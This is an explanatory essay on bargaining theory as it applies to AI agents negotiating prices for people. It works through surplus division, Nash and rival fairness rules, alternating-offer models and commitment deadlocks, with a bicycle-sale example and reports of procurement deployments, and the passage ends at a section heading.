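# Ultimatum offers and posted prices when AI agents negotiate for people

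## What is bargained over, and what it means to send an AI agent

In bargaining, two parties settle the terms of a deal that could benefit both, and each wants the larger share of the gain. Economists have studied it formally since John Nash's work in 1950, mostly with two people or two firms in mind. Since about 2021, companies have begun to hand the task to software, and language models (programs that read and write text) now exchange offers for buyers and sellers. Such a program can search for a price by trading offers with the other side, or it can name one price and refuse to change it.

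### One bicycle

A woman would sell her used bicycle for $60 or more, and a man would pay up to $100 for it. These are their reservation prices, the least a seller will accept and the most a buyer will pay. The $40 difference is the surplus, which is what they are bargaining over. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both better off than no sale, and the price determines how much of the surplus each gets.

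At $75 the buyer gains $25 and the seller $15. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, express such a split as shares of the surplus. If b is the buyer's reservation price, s the seller's and p the agreed price, the buyer's share is (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller's is (p − s)/(b − s). Here the buyer gets 62.5% and the seller 37.5%. The shares always sum to one, so once a deal is certain, one side can gain on the price only by the amount the other loses.

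If they make no deal, the seller keeps a bicycle that is worth $60 to her and the buyer keeps his money. This outcome is the disagreement point, and it gives each of them a gain of zero. The disagreement point can change, for example when the seller gets a better alternative. If a neighbour offers her $70, her reservation price rises to $70 and the surplus between her and the first buyer shrinks to $30.

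Most of the difficulty comes from neither of them knowing the other's limit. If the man's limit had been $50, no price would have suited both, and the right result would have been no sale. Bergemann and colleagues designed a third of the cases in their tournament of AI negotiators so that no price would suit both sides, to see whether the models would walk away when they should. A failed negotiation is therefore a loss only if some price would have benefited both sides, and the word "deadlock" is best kept for those failures. Similarly, the deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, is most informative when it covers only cases where a deal could have benefited both.

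### Three ways to reach a price

The buyer and seller can haggle. She asks $95, he offers $65, she comes down to $88, he goes up to $72, and they close at $80. She might instead have opened with an extreme figure, such as $140, to pull the final price towards it, a tactic called anchoring. Haggling takes time, and either of them may misjudge the other and leave too early, but each learns something about the other's limit from the offers. Haggling remains common online. Bergemann and colleagues cite research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations that follow this pattern.

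She can also make an ultimatum, a single offer of $90 that the buyer must accept or reject. He then chooses between gaining $10 and gaining nothing, so he accepts if he cares only about money. If she knew his limit, she could ask for $99 and keep $39 of the $40 surplus. Because she has to guess it, she may ask for too much, say $105, and then he refuses and neither of them gains anything. The buyer could also have moved first with an ultimatum of $65.

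Or she can tie an $80 price tag to the handlebars and wait for buyers. A posted price is an ultimatum to every passer-by, who can't make a counteroffer and can only buy or walk on. The price is also the same for everyone, whatever their limit. The man with the $100 limit buys and keeps $20 of surplus. A student with a $70 limit walks past, although a sale at $65 would have left both the student and the seller better off. A seller who haggled might have found that price for the student, and might also have got more than $80 from the man.

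A commitment is a step that makes backing down from an offer impossible or leaves the person who made it worse off for doing so. A seller who calls $90 her final offer, then runs after the buyer to take $80, was only bluffing. Suppose instead that she hands the bicycle to a friend, tells him to take $90 or bring it home, and boards a long flight. The friend has no authority to accept less and cannot reach her to ask for it, so a buyer who knows this can only accept or refuse, however well he argues. Shops get much the same effect from a cashier who cannot change the prices.

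In that arrangement the seller is the principal, the person for whom someone else bargains, and the friend is her agent. If an AI system makes, accepts and refuses offers for her instead, she is still the principal and the AI system is her agent.

### What an AI negotiating agent consists of

An AI agent is built on a general-purpose language model, usually the same one that powers a chatbot. The principal, or a company working for the principal, gives it private instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model reads before the conversation starts and the other side does not see. In the set-up of Bergemann and colleagues, the prompt contains the agent's role, its reservation price as a hard limit, the formula for its gain, a description of the item and a checking routine in which the agent identifies the price on offer, recalls its limit, calculates its gain and then decides. The prompt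 also includes expert advice to open aggressively, make smaller concessions as the talks go on and be ready to leave. Results from such an experiment therefore describe models that were already told to open aggressively, so any hard bargaining may partly reflect these instructions.

The agent acts through tools, which are commands that the surrounding software carries out. It can send a message, make a formal offer, accept or reject the other side's offer, look up past market prices, wait, or quit. On each turn the model writes private reasoning and then issues up to three commands, and the talks last at most ten rounds. Bergemann and colleagues separated messages from offers because in free conversation it is often unclear whether "$70" is a bid, a hypothetical, or a remark about what similar bicycles cost. With separate tools, a price of $70 is binding only if it is made as a formal offer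 and the other side accepts, which immediately completes the sale.

The talk still affects how the surplus is split. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts, and in some of them let the agents exchange only numbers. With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on both sides, removing the messages raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3%. With other models, removing them favoured the seller.

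This kit doesn't favour any one way of reaching a price. An agent that makes a series of offers is haggling. If it makes one offer and rejects everything else, it has issued an ultimatum, and if it does so with the same figure for every counterpart, it is running a posted price. Which of these it does depends on its instructions and the habits the model has from training. Liang and Xu describe the prompt as the agent's mandate, and a mandate need not describe the principal honestly. The bicycle seller can tell her agent that her floor is $75 even if her real floor is different.

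Such a floor is firmer when software enforces it than when it is only written in the prompt, because the model may not obey the prompt. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a test case in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the buyer's agent agreed to $900. Stronger models make this kind of mistake far less often. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none. Companies also do not rely on the model alone. Liang and Xu list the usual protections around commercial systems: approval rules, databases that check costs, escalation to staff and human sign-off. If the software itself blocks every sale below $90, the agent, like the friend with the bicycle, cannot go lower, whatever it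 writes in its messages.

### Where agents bargain now

Purchasing departments were the first to send AI agents to negotiate. A large company has thousands of small suppliers, known in the trade as the "long tail", whose contracts are not worth a professional buyer's time. Pactum, a start-up with Estonian founders, built its software for these contracts, and Fortune (2021) reported that Walmart was already a customer. Martin Rand, a co-founder, told the magazine that an average Fortune 500 company had $240 million tied up in inefficient deals of this kind.

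The best-documented case is a three-month pilot at Walmart Canada, which Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) summarises from a 2022 article in *Harvard Business Review*. The pilot involved 89 suppliers of things that Walmart uses but does not sell, such as carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending under negotiation and got more time to pay. It then extended the system to transport rates and some goods for resale, and 68% of the suppliers approached agreed to terms. By spring 2023 Pactum, the chatbot's vendor, was advertising talks with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at once and average savings of 3%, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Because the 3% is the vendor's own figure, the pilot's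 1.5% is probably the safer guide to what the early system achieved.

Remko van Hoek, a supply-chain researcher who studied the system with Walmart executives, called it "controlled AI" on a Walton College podcast. Human buyers chose which suppliers to approach, provided the data and developed the negotiation scenarios, and the bot carried them out. Van Hoek also named a benefit for small suppliers, who generally had to accept Walmart's standard terms before the bot but could now discuss them. The software replaced fixed terms with a limited kind of haggling, because haggling had become cheap enough to be worth doing. Automation can evidently move a market away from fixed terms as well as towards them.

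Companies give their agents different amounts of authority. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) distinguishes systems that only assist a human negotiator, semi-autonomous systems that can adjust terms within set limits, and fully autonomous systems that close deals themselves. It classes Walmart's system as fully autonomous for replenishment terms on frequently bought, low-margin items, where no human approves the result. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approved the final agreement, and the telecom operators Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used semi-autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were all running AI negotiators at scale with binding terms. A contract that a manager has approved is also binding, so the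 later report is not good evidence that Maersk or Vodafone had stopped requiring human approval.

Other vendors have followed. Liang and Xu name Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit, which manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers, and Accio, an Alibaba product whose agents negotiate prices with suppliers. In September 2026 Vertice (2026) launched Ana, an agent for software purchases, and reported a record of more than 4,000 negotiations covering $500 million of spending. These are again a company's own figures.

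Private individuals have less to choose from. Kern (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* that CarEdge, a service for American car buyers, offers automated negotiation with dealers. Retailers can still decide, however, whether to give a customer's agent access. The nearest thing to an agent for the bicycle seller is FishBargain, which bargains for individual sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Liang and Xu count it among the systems in use, while Bergemann and colleagues describe it only as a system its developers tested with real sellers. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers behind the iPhone example, advised consumers in June 2025 to use shopping agents to find information but not yet to make decisions.

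Experiments with AI negotiators have gone much further than business use. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had 278 people from more than 40 countries write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents over imaginary deals, such as the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025, also over imaginary sales. A marketplace called Project Deal came closer to commerce, since its agents traded real belongings of employees at the AI company Anthropic.

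Real-world use differs from the experiments partly in whom the agent negotiates with. In the Walmart pilot, an agent with narrow limits worked for a very large buyer and negotiated with a human supplier, who could stop to think and come back later. In the experiments, agents negotiate with each other, often with wide freedom over what to demand. Vaccaro and colleagues note that AI agents have begun to negotiate legal contracts with each other outside the laboratory, but nearly all the detailed evidence about negotiation between agents comes from tests.

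It is also the situation in which fixed demands can do the most harm. If the bicycle seller's agent will not go below $90, a flexible buyer will probably pay that, and she gains $30 of the $40. If the buyer's agent will not go above $70, he also gains $30 when the seller is flexible. Each instruction looks sensible to the person who writes it, but there is no sale when the two agents meet. Will agents that bargain for people move towards such fixed demands, and what follows if both sides do?

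## Dividing the surplus by principles both sides could accept

Two agents could avoid a deadlock over incompatible demands if both based their demands on the same rule for dividing the surplus. Economists have searched for such a rule by the axiomatic method, in which they write down conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable division should meet and then prove which rule meets them all. Two strangers may find it easier to agree on general conditions than on a price, and the conditions then determine the price.

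### Nash's rule

Nash (1950) introduced this method in *The Bargaining Problem*. He described what each side wants with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. For someone who does not mind risk, utility is the number of dollars gained, but many people are more cautious. Suppose the man who wants the bicycle values a gain at the square root of its dollar amount. He is then indifferent between $10 for certain and a coin toss for $40 or nothing, because √10 is half of √40. Someone who did not mind risk would want $20 in place of the coin toss.

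Nash set the utility of no deal at zero for both sides. His conditions, in the modern form that Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives them, are these:

- Efficiency: no other available deal would make one side better off without hurting the other.
- Symmetry: if the two sides are in interchangeable positions, they gain equal utility.
- Scale invariance: a change in the units of one side's utility scale does not change the deal.
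- Contraction independence: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

The only rule that meets all four selects the deal that maximises the product of the two utility gains. If the seller of the bicycle gains x dollars, the buyer gains 40 − x. If each side's utility equals its gain in dollars, the product is x(40 − x), which is largest at x = 20, and the price is $80. For the cautious buyer, the product is x√(40 − x), which is largest at x = 26.67, so the price is $86.67 and he pays $6.67 more because of his caution. Kıbrıs notes the general result that, under Nash's rule, a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent.

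The cautious buyer's case shows how the proof works. Scale invariance lets us measure the seller's gain in units of $26.67 and the buyer's utility in units of √13.33, so that Nash's deal gives each of them one unit. At a price that gives the seller u units, the buyer gets √(3 − 2u). This is never more than 2 − u, because (2 − u)² exceeds 3 − 2u by (u − 1)². So no price gives them more than two units in total.

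The bicycle deals are part of a larger problem in which every pair of gains that adds up to two or less is available. The two sides are interchangeable in the larger problem, so efficiency and symmetry together select one unit each. That deal is also available for the bicycle, so by contraction independence it must be the choice there too. The same steps work for any other bargaining problem in which the two sides can also agree to lotteries between deals.

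### Two rival rules

Much of that proof depends on contraction independence, the axiom that economists dispute most. Nash defended it by arguing that two people who regard a deal as fair should be willing to rule out some of the other deals in advance. But the deals they rule out may include the best ones for one side, and it is not obvious that losing those should leave the fair deal unchanged.

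Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Nash's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced contraction independence with a monotonicity condition. Under this condition, you must not end up worse off if new deals become available and the other side's best possible outcome stays the same. These four axioms also lead to a unique rule.

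Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose two firms score possible contracts from 0, for no deal, to 100, for the best each could hope for. One contract gives each firm 70, and two others give 100 to one firm and 0 to the other. Nash's rule selects the first contract. If a new contract then offers 100 to the first firm and 60 to the second, Nash's rule selects that instead, because 100 × 60 is more than 70 × 70. The second firm loses 10 points even though the firms have gained an option and lost none. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of its best possible gain. Here that is about 71 points each, which the firms can reach on average by a lottery between the new contract and the one that gives the second firm 100.

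In the bicycle sale, the best possible outcome for either side is to gain the whole $40. If the seller gains x dollars, her fraction is x/40 and the cautious buyer's is √((40 − x)/40). The two fractions are equal when the seller gains $24.72, so the price is $84.72.

The egalitarian rule, which Ehud Kalai derived from axioms in 1977, gives both sides the same gain over no deal. It meets a stronger monotonicity condition, under which adding possible deals never hurts anyone. But it gives up scale invariance, because gains can be compared only on a common scale. If that scale is money, the bicycle sells for $80 whatever the buyer's attitude to risk. If the rule is applied to raw utilities, the price depends on the unit of currency. Setting the seller's gain equal to the square root of the buyer's gain gives a price of $65.84 when gains are measured in dollars and $60.63 when they are measured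 in cents. So people who want equal gains have to agree first on what to measure, and in a sale money is the obvious choice.

| Rule | How it divides | Price if both take money at face value | Price with the cautious buyer | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of utility gains | $80 | $86.67 | Monotonicity |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of the best possible gain | $80 | $84.72 | Contraction independence |
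| Egalitarian, in money | Equal gains in dollars | $80 | $80 | Scale invariance |

### When two fair-minded agents deadlock

Suppose the seller's agent insists on Nash's rule, which gives the seller $26.67, and the buyer's agent insists on equal money, which gives the buyer $20. These claims add up to $46.67, but the surplus is only $40, so there is no sale. Neither agent is being greedy by its own standard, and each can cite a theorem in its defence. I expect such clashes to be common, since principals will tend to think the rule that favours them is fairer.

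Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with trained agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In their simplest example, two people want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, one gains 4 and the other 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gains 2, and if they go separately they gain nothing. Someone who wants the largest total prefers Bach (5 against 4), and someone who cares most about the worse-off person prefers Stravinsky. Nash's rule maximizes the product of their average gains, which here means tossing a coin, for averages of 3 and 1.5.

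Such disagreement arises only when there is some asymmetry between the two sides. When their positions are interchangeable, every impartial rule leads to the same division, which is why all three rules gave $80 as long as both sides took money at face value. Impartial rules also exclude some demands. If one deal is worth 15 to the first person and 10 to the second, and another is worth 1 and 11, no impartial rule selects the other deal, because swapping its payoffs gives 11 and 1, and both people still do better with 15 and 10.

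In the main experiment, two agents moved around a grid and collected coins. Picking up one kind of coin required both agents and benefited one more than the other. Either agent could pick up the other kind alone. Stastny and colleagues trained small neural networks to play by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcomes of its own attempts. Some learned to maximise the total gain, while others learned a rule that also penalised inequality and so let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin alone. Both types of agent punished a partner that seemed to be cheating. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs, much as two companies' agents might meet, and scored each pair on a scale where 0 is a failure to cooperate and 1 is the best result under either rule.

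Pairs in which both agents maximised the total scored 0.82, and pairs in which both penalised inequality scored 0.95. When the two agents followed different rules, the score depended on which agent followed which rule. One arrangement scored only 0.12, partly because agents mistook the other's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. The reverse arrangement scored 0.92, most likely because each agent asked for no more than the other was ready to give. Similarly, in the bicycle sale, a seller's agent content with $20 can easily reach a deal with a buyer's agent that follows Nash's rule and expects only $13.33.

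Stastny and colleagues also built agents that accept both rules and switch when they notice their partner following a different one. Making one side flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on the side. But the flexible agent ends up with its partner's preferred rule. A buyer's agent that accepts either equal money or Nash's rule will pay $86.67 to a seller's agent that accepts only Nash's, so each principal has a reason to send an inflexible agent.

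These were small networks with a fixed procedure for switching rules, and they could not discuss the rules as language models can. But they knew each other's rewards exactly, so the failures came from the conflict between their rules and not from the secrecy that makes real bargaining harder.

### Haggling towards Nash's price

Nash assumed that two rational people "would simply agree" to the solution. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein gave a better explanation of why self-interested bargainers would follow a fair rule, using a model in which neither side cares about fairness. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the model in full. The seller makes an offer, and the buyer either accepts it or makes a counteroffer. The seller can then accept or refuse that counteroffer, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. Both sides know everything about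 the surplus and about each other, and both prefer to settle early. A discount factor measures this impatience. If the seller's discount factor is 0.9, a gain in the next round is worth 90% as much to her as the same gain now.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 for the seller and 0.8 for the buyer. The seller gets a share x of the surplus when she makes the offer, and the buyer gets a share y when he does. She has to offer him only what he could get by refusing, which is y one round later, worth 0.8y to him now. So x = 1 − 0.8y, and by the same reasoning y = 1 − 0.9x, which gives x = 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. She asks for $88.57 and he accepts at once. If he had made the first offer, the price would have been $85.71.

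This is also the only outcome that rests on credible threats, which are threats a bargainer would want to carry out if the moment came. Let m be the least the seller could get in any such outcome when she makes the offer, and M the most the buyer could get when he does. He can get at most 0.8M by refusing her offer, so m is at least 1 − 0.8M. He must leave her at least 0.9m when he makes the offer, so M is at most 1 − 0.9m. Combining the two gives m ≥ 0.2 + 0.72m, so m is at least 71%. The same argument with "least" and "most" exchanged shows that she can't get more than 71% either.

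Part of her share comes from moving first, and this advantage shrinks as the rounds get shorter. If each round took half as long, the discount factors would rise to about 0.95 and 0.89, and her share would fall to 69.7%. As the time between offers approaches zero, her share approaches 67.9%, no matter who makes the first offer. A weighted version of Nash's rule, which gives the more patient side more weight, produces the same split. When both sides are equally patient, the weights are equal and the price is $80, as under Nash's own rule.

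Bargainers may also settle because they fear that the talks will collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, analysed both motives and found that the outcome approaches a Nash solution in each case as the pressure to agree becomes negligible. Suppose neither side minds waiting, but every refusal carries a 10% risk of ending the talks. The seller would then offer the cautious buyer a price of $88.04, and he would offer her $85.24. With a 1% risk, the offers are $86.80 and $86.53. As the risk approaches zero, both offers approach $86.67, the price under Nash's rule. The economist Rasmusen suggests that such pressure evens out the shares of similar bargainers because whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough.

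All of this depends on both sides being free to make counteroffers. Suppose only the seller can make offers, and let M now be the most the buyer could ever get. If he refuses an offer, he can only wait for her next one, which is worth at most 0.8M to him now, so she never needs to give him more than that. M is therefore at most 0.8M, which is possible only if M is zero, so the seller takes the whole surplus. A deadline also favors whoever makes the last offer, though less strongly, because that offer is an ultimatum. If the talks stop after ten offers and the buyer makes the last one, the seller's share in the example drops from 71% to 58%.

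Binmore and colleagues' 1989 survey reports that if delay costs each side a fixed sum per round, the side with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the surplus. There may also be no unique outcome when prices come in whole cents. If two people divide a dollar and a round of delay costs them less than 1% of its value, any division can be stable. The survey treats this as a minor problem because the smallest coin usually matters less than the time between offers. That reasoning is less convincing for software that can exchange offers in seconds. On a $40 surplus, a round of delay would have to cost at least one cent, or one part in 4,000, to rule such outcomes out, and a few seconds' delay rarely costs that much.

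### Who sets the procedure, and who knows the utilities

Rubinstein's model replaces an enforcer with a procedure, but other procedures lead to other rules. An auction for the right to make the first proposal can produce the Kalai–Smorodinsky division, although Binmore and his co-authors doubted whether that counts as bargaining in the usual sense. *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) surveys dozens of such results. In one, alternating offers lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky division when disagreement does the bargainers a lot of harm, and to Nash's when it does them little. For AI agents, the marketplace's software determines who may make offers and when, so its owner could favour one division over another without mentioning fairness. Many of the procedures require information about the bargainers that an outside planner lacks, though Serrano notes that economists can often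 adapt them to work without it.

The bargainers may lack that information too. Nash assumed that each fully knows the other's tastes, but the bicycle seller doesn't know the buyer's limit, let alone how he feels about risk. The buyer may never have put a number on that himself, and his agent has only the information he has given it.

He also has a reason to lie. If his agent presents him as someone who takes money at face value, Nash's rule gives a price of $80 instead of $86.67. Kıbrıs describes a more general result from 1979. Under Nash's rule, each side does best to claim the least caution its preferences allow, and when the two sides are dividing a single good, they split it equally. Lies about risk would thus lead the Nash agent and the equal-money agent to the same price. Both agents would still need the true reservation prices to calculate it, and a principal can lie about those too.

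## How a commitment wins, and what happens when two collide

Rubinstein's equally patient bargainers end up near an even split because each can make a counteroffer. If one of them can't, the price moves almost to the limit of what he will accept. A single final offer has this effect, as does anything that stops a bargainer from withdrawing a demand.

### The ultimatum, solved from the end

A seller who knows that a buyer will pay at most $100 for her bicycle can take nearly the whole surplus with an ultimatum of $99. Game theorists show this by backward induction, which starts with the buyer's decision because it comes last. He gains $1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so he accepts, and the seller can work this out before she makes the offer. If he also accepts when he gains nothing, she can ask for $100.

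The buyer could announce beforehand that he will refuse any price above $80. If the seller believed him, she would ask for $80 and he would never have to carry out the threat. But once she has asked for $99, refusing would lose him a dollar and gain him nothing, so a seller who reasons backwards ignores the announcement.

This solution needs many assumptions. The buyer cares only about his own money, and the seller knows both this and his limit. She can't return with a lower price after a refusal, and he knows it. They will not meet again and nobody is watching, so he gains nothing from a reputation for refusing. He also can't commit himself before she makes her offer. Real people often break the first assumption by turning down small shares.

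Dropping the last assumption reverses the result. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide €12. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so together they gained €10 by agreeing. In a plain ultimatum between self-interested players, the proposer would keep that whole gain. In another version, the responder first set a minimum that she could not lower, and the proposer saw it before making an offer. A responder who sets the minimum at €10 leaves the proposer with the €2 he would get anyway, so he may as well agree. She has in effect made the ultimatum, although he still formally proposes.

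In practice, responders set minimums at or slightly above half, less than proposers took in the plain ultimatum. When both sides could commit simultaneously, they also chose figures close to an even split. In the late rounds, almost every pair reached a deal in both commitment versions, while refusals still wasted money in the plain ultimatum. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results. The rules rewarded a demand of €10, so the restraint came from the people, and an AI agent will show it only if it is trained or instructed to.

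### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining around such steps. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which he reprinted in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

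He started from the puzzle of how two sides settle on a price when any price between $60 and $100 is better for both than no sale. Whichever price in that range they are discussing, at least one side would accept a worse one rather than lose the sale, and the other side knows it. Each therefore concedes or holds out according to what it expects the other to do. A bargainer who visibly cannot concede settles the price, because the other side has no further concession to wait for.

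Schelling's example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off, so he won't do it, and he only has to show the seller the contract. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet has then only moved the bargaining to the third party. It works best if the third party is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating.

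For a commitment to work in this theory, the other side must see it and believe it will hold, and it must come first. A secret commitment gives up flexibility and gains nothing. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides know each other's limits, whoever says the words first wins. If they bargain by mail, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale, though neither could have seen the mistake at the time. A person who cannot receive messages has an advantage here if the other side knows it, because no message can deter him from committing.

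Commitments that are only partly visible and partly reliable are more common in practice. Union officials stir up their members before wage talks so that management can see the officials would lose their posts if they accepted less than they demanded. A government points out that its legislature will not meet again in time to change the law. A firm with many customers can say that a concession to one would oblige it to offer the same to all, which is convincing only if the other customers would find out. Any of these devices can also backfire by committing a negotiator to a demand that the other side cannot meet.

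In the essay, hiring an agent is one such device. A principal can give an agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them, or can choose an agent with different incentives, such as an insurer that fights small claims to protect its reputation. Chlaß and Miettinen cite a 2001 experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy in which a proposer or responder benefited from sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. The choice of agent can also weaken a principal's position. Schelling noted that agents whose pay depends more on reaching a deal than on its terms have little reason to hold out.

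### When both agents are firm

The bicycle sale shows what happens when both sides can use the device. Each principal chooses an agent before the talks, without seeing the other's choice. A firm agent demands $32 of the $40 surplus and cannot accept less. A flexible agent splits the surplus evenly with another flexible agent and gives in to a firm one.

| | Buyer's agent is flexible | Buyer's agent is firm |
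|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent is flexible | $20 each, at a price of $80 | Seller $8, buyer $32, at a price of $68 |
| Seller's agent is firm | Seller $32, buyer $8, at a price of $92 | No sale, nothing for either |

A principal gets more with a firm agent if the other side's agent is flexible ($32 rather than $20), but more with a flexible agent if the other side's is firm ($8 rather than nothing). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one side is firm and the other gives way, and each principal prefers the one in which its own agent is firm. Schelling described a game with the same structure, between players called North and East. Whichever player commits first wins, but if both commit by mistake, they are stuck. Biologists call this the hawk-dove game, and Rasmusen also relates toughness in bargaining to it.

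If neither side can go first, there is also an equilibrium in which each agent is firm with probability p. A firm agent earns $32 if the other is flexible and nothing if both are firm, so on average it gets 32(1 − p). A flexible agent gets 8p + 20(1 − p) on average. The two are equal when p is 0.6, so both agents are firm in 36% of negotiations, which end in deadlock. Each principal expects 32 × 0.4, or $12.80, compared with $20 if both agents were flexible.

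In a large market, the 60% can be the share of principals who send firm agents, so no principal has to choose at random. If only 30% did, a firm agent would earn $22.40 on average and a flexible one $16.40, so more principals would switch to firm agents until the share reached 60% and both kinds earned the same. Everyone would then earn $7.20 less on average than in a market without firm agents.

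The equilibrium share of firm agents also depends on the size of their demand. For a demand of D dollars, it is (D − 20)/20. With a demand of $24, 20% of agents are firm, 4% of negotiations fail and each side expects $19.20. With a demand of $36, 80% are firm, 64% of negotiations fail and each side expects $7.20. More agents are firm when the demand is larger because a firm agent gets more from a flexible one, but most of that amount is then lost to deadlocks.

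The table leaves out an agent that insists on exactly half. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen let strategies compete in a population and found that, when the size of the surplus is certain, evolution favours bargainers who accept half or more and refuse anything less. A firm agent that demands $32 earns nothing from them. But whenever an even-split agent meets a firm one, it loses the $8 that a flexible agent would have taken, so a principal is tempted to use a flexible agent and rely on others to refuse. If more than 62.5% of the agents became flexible, a demand of $32 would pay again. Ellingsen also found that flexible behaviour tends to appear when the surplus is uncertain, as it usually is when two strangers negotiate.

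### Commitments that may not hold

So far we have assumed that a firm agent always stays firm. Now suppose that each side's attempt to commit holds with probability q, independently of the other's, and that an agent whose commitment fails behaves like a flexible one. A principal can attempt a commitment or leave the agent flexible from the start.

If the other side makes no attempt, attempting is clearly better. It brings $32 when it holds and $20 when it fails, or 20 + 12q dollars on average, and staying flexible brings $20. If the other side does attempt, staying flexible brings 8q + 20(1 − q), which is 20 − 12q. Attempting then leads to one of four outcomes:

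- Both commitments hold, with probability q², and neither side gets anything.
- Only one's own holds, with probability q(1 − q), and it brings $32.
- Only the other side's holds, with the same probability, which leaves $8.
- Both fail, with probability (1 − q)², and each side gets $20.

If both sides attempt a commitment and each attempt holds with probability q, each side expects 40q(1 − q) + 20(1 − q)² dollars, which simplifies to 20(1 − q²). A side that stays flexible while the other attempts a commitment expects 20 − 12q dollars. Attempting one is better when 20q² is less than 12q, or when q is below 0.6. Below that threshold, each side does best to attempt a commitment whatever the other does, and the negotiation deadlocks with probability q². If commitments hold half the time, a quarter of negotiations fail and each side expects $15. Both would prefer the $20 they would get with two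 flexible agents, but a principal who alone stayed flexible would expect only $14.

When the reliability of commitments exceeds 0.6, attempting one is no longer the best choice against every opponent, because collisions are too likely, and the choice again resembles the game in the table. In that game's mixed equilibrium, just enough principals stop attempting commitments that the share of agents that are actually firm stays at 60%. The deadlock rate therefore rises with reliability to 36% and stays there.

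Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of such collisions in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes it and works through a simplified version, in which both sides announce demands before they know what backing down will cost them. Each side then learns its own cost, but not the other's, and decides whether to stick to its demand. The cost is either zero or more than the whole surplus. If the probability q of the high cost is below one half, every equilibrium includes some chance of deadlock. For any q, there is also an equilibrium in which deadlock occurs with probability q², as in the bicycle sale.

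Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a harsher result in 2008. In their model, as Dutta reports, each attempt to commit to a demand has a fixed chance of success, and both sides end up demanding the entire surplus. The formula for the bicycle shows why. Attempting to commit is best whatever the other side does when q, the chance of success, is below (D − 20)/20. For a demand of $40 this limit is 1, so attempting is best whenever success is uncertain. Neither side has a reason to demand less, because if both commitments hold, the sale is lost whether the demand is $32 or $40, and if only one's own holds, the higher demand brings more.

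Dutta objects that the chance of holding firm should depend on the demand. In his model, the cost of backing down can take any value from zero to more than the surplus, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before they decide whether to give in. A greedy demand leaves the other side with less to gain by conceding, so that side is more likely to hold out, and the greedy side has to retreat more often. Deadlock disappears if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough. Dutta goes further in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, where bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once. When concessions are very costly, they divide the surplus by Ehud Kalai's rule, whose simplest case is equal gains.

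The two lines of work disagree about what happens after two commitments collide. A price floor in a program does not respond to the other side's demand, which fits Ellingsen and Miettinen's fixed probability. If a manager reviews each refusal and weighs embarrassment against a lost sale, Dutta's model fits better. Deals that need many parties to agree are even more fragile. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* extends uncertain commitments to larger groups and finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone has to agree. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave a stubborn party out.

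### Pretending to be stubborn

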